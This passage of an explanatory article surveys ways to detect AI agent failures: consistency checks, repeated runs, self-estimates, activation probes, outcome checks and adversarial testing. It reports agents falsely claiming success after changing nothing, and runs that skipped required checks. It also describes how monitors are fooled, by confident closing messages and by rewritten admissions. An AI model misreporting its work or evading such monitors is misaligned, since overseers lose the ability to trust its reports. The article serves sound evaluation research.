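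Chess gives a cleaner test because the rules fix which positions are equivalent. *Beyond Accuracy*, a study that began in 2025, had six language models evaluate 500 pawnless positions and the same positions rotated by 180 degrees. It counted two evaluations as consistent if they were within three pawns of each other. Even with this generous margin, the share of consistent pairs ranged from only 1.6% for DeepSeek Chat to 10.6% for Grok 4.1 Fast. In 818 answers, the models misread the board and rejected a rotated position for having more than one king on one side, although every position had exactly one king of each colour.

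Swapping the colours should only reverse the sign of the evaluation. The average error was about two pawns for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, and nearly eight for Grok, but these averages exclude refusals and forced-mate scores. In the rotation test, GPT-5.1's average gap of 25 pawns is hard to compare with DeepSeek's 10, because DeepSeek's average covers only 32 of the 500 pairs and excludes the ways it failed on most of the others. Five of the six models also answered without reasoning first, so the results are a poor guide to what a late-2026 model can do with time to think.

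Outside chess, a consistency check can report errors that aren't real. *LLMORPH* (2026) describes about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, with an average failure rate of 18%. The researchers checked 937 of these failures by hand and found that only about 62% were real, according to *From Untestable to Testable* (2026). False alarms occur because two sentences that a program treats as equivalent often differ in meaning, and their share ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the rule and the task. The method takes only two or three model calls per input. It misses errors that are consistent with the model's other answers, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out. This is its main gap, and the same one that KataGo's rings exposed.

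### Repeated runs and second opinions

Running an agent several times on the same task checks its consistency without requiring a related question. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions that require combining facts from several texts. Accuracy was 82% to 87% when the ten runs followed at most two different sequences of actions, and 41% to 65% when they followed four or more. For detecting wrong answers, this disagreement had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.78. In a smaller comparison of three models, its AUROC was 0.65 to 0.74, compared with 0.48 to 0.55 for the agents' stated confidence.

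Runs agree less on hard questions, which partly explains the link between agreement and accuracy. After Mehta controlled for difficulty, the link held for three models but disappeared for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

An agent can use the signal by answering only when three runs agree. This raised accuracy to 87% or 88% for three of the models but left about 40% of questions unanswered. It had almost no effect for Gemini 3 Pro. Three runs cost between $0.03 and $0.15 per question. Answering every question by majority vote instead added at most two percentage points to accuracy, because the agents tended to repeat their errors. Of Claude's errors, 61% were on questions where it repeatedly followed much the same path to a wrong answer, compared with 25% for the weaker Llama 3.1. If this pattern is general, checking for agreement will miss a larger share of errors as models improve.

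In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) used five models to compare the cost of several signals on tasks that require tools, such as changing a booking.

| Signal | Extra work per task | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities the model gave to the words of its actions | None | 0.628 |
| The model's assessment of its own run | One model call | 0.691 |
| Similar actions in repeated runs | Three more runs | 0.705 |
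| Same result in repeated runs, according to another model | Three more runs and three model calls | 0.686 |
| Similar closing messages in repeated runs | Three more runs and six calls to a small model | 0.603 |

These averages use the best version of each signal for each model and type of task, so they are too high for someone who must choose a version in advance. For one model on telecom tasks, the word probabilities had an AUROC of 0.73 when averaged over all turns of the conversation, but 0.23 when taken from the first turn alone. Agreement between repeated runs can also be misleading. GPT-4o mini completed only 11% of the telecom tasks, so most of its runs agreed in that they had failed, and the model that compared their results had an AUROC of 0.34, worse than guessing.

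A developer can also ask different models the same question. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. But the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time, so the majority often chose a shared misconception.

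Choosing models from different companies may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more errors, and so do more accurate models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), however, models acting as judges shared about as many errors across companies as within one. The two papers measured different tasks, but neither supports treating each extra vote as independent evidence.

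Adding a judge that checks solutions in a different way is more promising than adding a model from another developer. *Theoria* (2026) combines a verifier that checks a solution one rewriting step at a time with two language models that judge it as a whole. The three had similar precision but largely failed on different problems. Their majority vote had a precision of 93.6% and covered 58.9% of the problems, both higher than for any of the three alone. Only 15 problems fooled any of them, though, which is a small sample. A different design also doesn't guarantee different errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a specialised kind of judge and found that the language models repeated nearly all of its confident errors.

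### Asking the agent for its chances

The detection method that takes the least compute is to ask a model for the agent's chance of success. Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate copy of the agent's model for this estimate at several points in each of 100 software repairs.

| When the model estimated | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 70% | 99% | 64% |
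| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After an ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After a search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

The estimates fell during the work, but they fell almost equally for repairs that succeeded and repairs that failed, so the drop did not help identify failures. Claude's estimate fell from 58% to 17%, which was closer to the truth, but its AUROC also fell, from 0.62 at the quarter mark to 0.52 at three quarters.

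Seeing the finished repair didn't help either. The AUROC was 0.53 to 0.64 for estimates made beforehand and 0.51 to 0.58 after an ordinary review. With 100 tasks, the drop could be chance for any one model, but it occurred in all three. The researchers suspect that a plausible-looking repair reassures the reviewer. In one case, the model named the main risk beforehand and estimated a 45% chance of success, then raised its estimate to 82% after reading a repair that failed.

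Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the share of failed repairs that it gave a 70% or higher chance of being correct from 72% to 45%. It also raised the cost per repair from $0.23 to $0.52. For Claude and Gemini, the estimates fell further for bad repairs than for good ones, as a useful warning requires. For GPT, they fell equally for both. A standard statistical correction, which rescales a model's estimates to fit known results, reduced GPT's average calibration error much further, from 0.42 to 0.01.

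That near-perfect figure is little evidence of how well the method detects failures. An agent that succeeds on 35% of tasks and reports 35% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates can't show which tasks it will fail. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' confidence was too high to read as a probability but still useful for ranking.

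Training improves the ranking somewhat. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded small agents in text-based worlds for stating a confidence that matched the outcome. The agents learned to recognize early in a task whether it was a kind they tend to fail. They did not clearly learn to tell a failing attempt from a successful one at the same task, and someone supervising a single run needs that distinction. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, fitted a simple model to features of the whole run instead of asking the agent how confident it was, and the model beat the usual methods on eight benchmarks. Both approaches need runs with known results, and both may fail on tasks unlike the ones in those runs.

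### Reading internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads a network's activations instead of its output. If a model's activations contained evidence of failure that was missing from its text, a probe might find it. In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) trained small language models to write an explanation followed by a claim that a program could check. Along with each model, they trained a linear probe to predict the result of the check from the model's activations over the explanation.

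In a Go test, a classifier based on the model's activations identified with 81% accuracy which of ten win-rate bands KataGo had assigned to the position. In a programming test, it was 98.6% accurate, even though the model's explanations described unrelated algorithms. A model's activations can therefore contain correct information when its explanation is nonsense, so probes may be more reliable than reading the explanation.

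The result doesn't directly apply to a finished agent, because training had pushed the models to make the information readable. In an artificial task without that push, the classifier was only 3.9% accurate, even though the model output the right claim up to 75% of the time. A probe can also learn errors from its labels. If it learns KataGo's win rates perfectly, it will output 99% for a doomed ring, as KataGo does. To detect the misjudgment, it would have to be trained on actual results from positions that include rings. A trained probe takes almost no compute to run, but it needs access to the model's internals, which companies that sell models as a service don't usually provide. Ananthula and Kumarappan did not test whether a probe predicts an agent's failures.

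### Checking what happened

Customer-service benchmarks can check whether the database is in the correct state after a conversation. This check doesn't depend on what the agent believes or writes. A company that wants the same assurance has to specify the correct end state for every request, which often takes most of the effort, so many companies use a language model to judge the conversation instead.

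Advani tested five judge models with five ways of prompting them, in some cases including the full task specification. None exceeded an AUROC of 0.65. The judges treated a confident closing message as evidence of success. They rated agents that reported failure as more likely to have failed than agents that falsely claimed success, although both groups had failed every time. AUROC gives the fairer comparison with the word classifier, which scored 0.83 on new tasks, while the best judge scored 0.64. Advani also reports that the best judge caught 13% of false successes when it flagged a tenth of the conversations, compared with 72% for the classifier. That comparison is unfair to the judge, because the judge's figures imply that nearly half of its test conversations were false successes, and flagging a tenth of such a set can't catch more than about 22% of them.

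The classifier takes about a millisecond per conversation and the judge about four seconds. However, the classifier learns the vocabulary of one business, so moving it between airline and retail conversations reduced its AUROC to below 0.70. A simple version needed 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind to get back to around 0.8.

The same approach worked in AppWorld, a set of tasks such as sending payments and managing playlists. A classifier that saw only the sequence of commands scored 0.95, while the judges' best score was 0.54. The sign of false success was that the agent read a lot of data, changed nothing and then reported that it was done.

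Checking the end state directly also misses some failures. Advani cites work by Cao and colleagues in which 27% to 78% of the runs counted as successes had broken the rules along the way, for instance by skipping a required check. The benchmark counted them because the database looked right at the end. An outcome check also happens only after the agent has acted. A missing refund can still be issued at that point, but it is too late to stop a malicious package that other systems have already installed.

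People can judge cases that nobody has written a program to check, but their time is limited. At five minutes per alarm, a reviewer would need more than 52 hours for the 630 alarms in the opening example, and would spend most of that time on decisions that were right.

### Three hundred clean trials and an opponent

Suppose an agent gets through 300 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of that is (1 − p)^300. This falls to 5% when

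$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.00994$$

so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Bounding it at 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials. The trials have to be independent, and ten runs on each of 30 tasks would count for much less than 300 different tasks, since agents tend to repeat their mistakes.

Like a calibration figure, the bound applies only to the mix of situations from which the tester drew the trials. If an agent always fails in one kind of situation and never fails elsewhere, and that situation makes up 0.1% of the mix, its failure rate is 0.1%, well within the bound. There is a 74% chance that 300 random trials never include the situation, in which case they give no information about how the agent handles it. An opponent who has found the situation can create it every time, raising the failure rate to 100%. KataGo's adversary did this with rings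 of stones, which are seldom in danger in ordinary games.

Balogh and Jelasity's chess models also rarely made illegal moves until an adversary induced them. Fluri and colleagues found a similar pattern in a small model that predicts whether a court case involves a human-rights violation. Rewording a randomly chosen fact reversed the prediction only when the model's estimate was already near 50%. Rewording the fact the model weighted most flipped half of its "no violation" predictions.

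In both tests, a program could recognise a failure immediately because it appeared as an illegal move or a reversed prediction. An automated opponent for a customer-service agent would need many attempts and an outcome check to recognise when it had made the agent fail. It would overlook any failure that the check missed.

Alarms have the same weakness as trials, because a catch rate of 70% is an average over the errors in some test set. When Advani rewrote honest admissions of failure in the style of a confident success, both the classifiers and the judges changed their verdicts in roughly 20% to 25% of cases. The test was preliminary and used a simple rewrite, without an opponent trained against the alarm.
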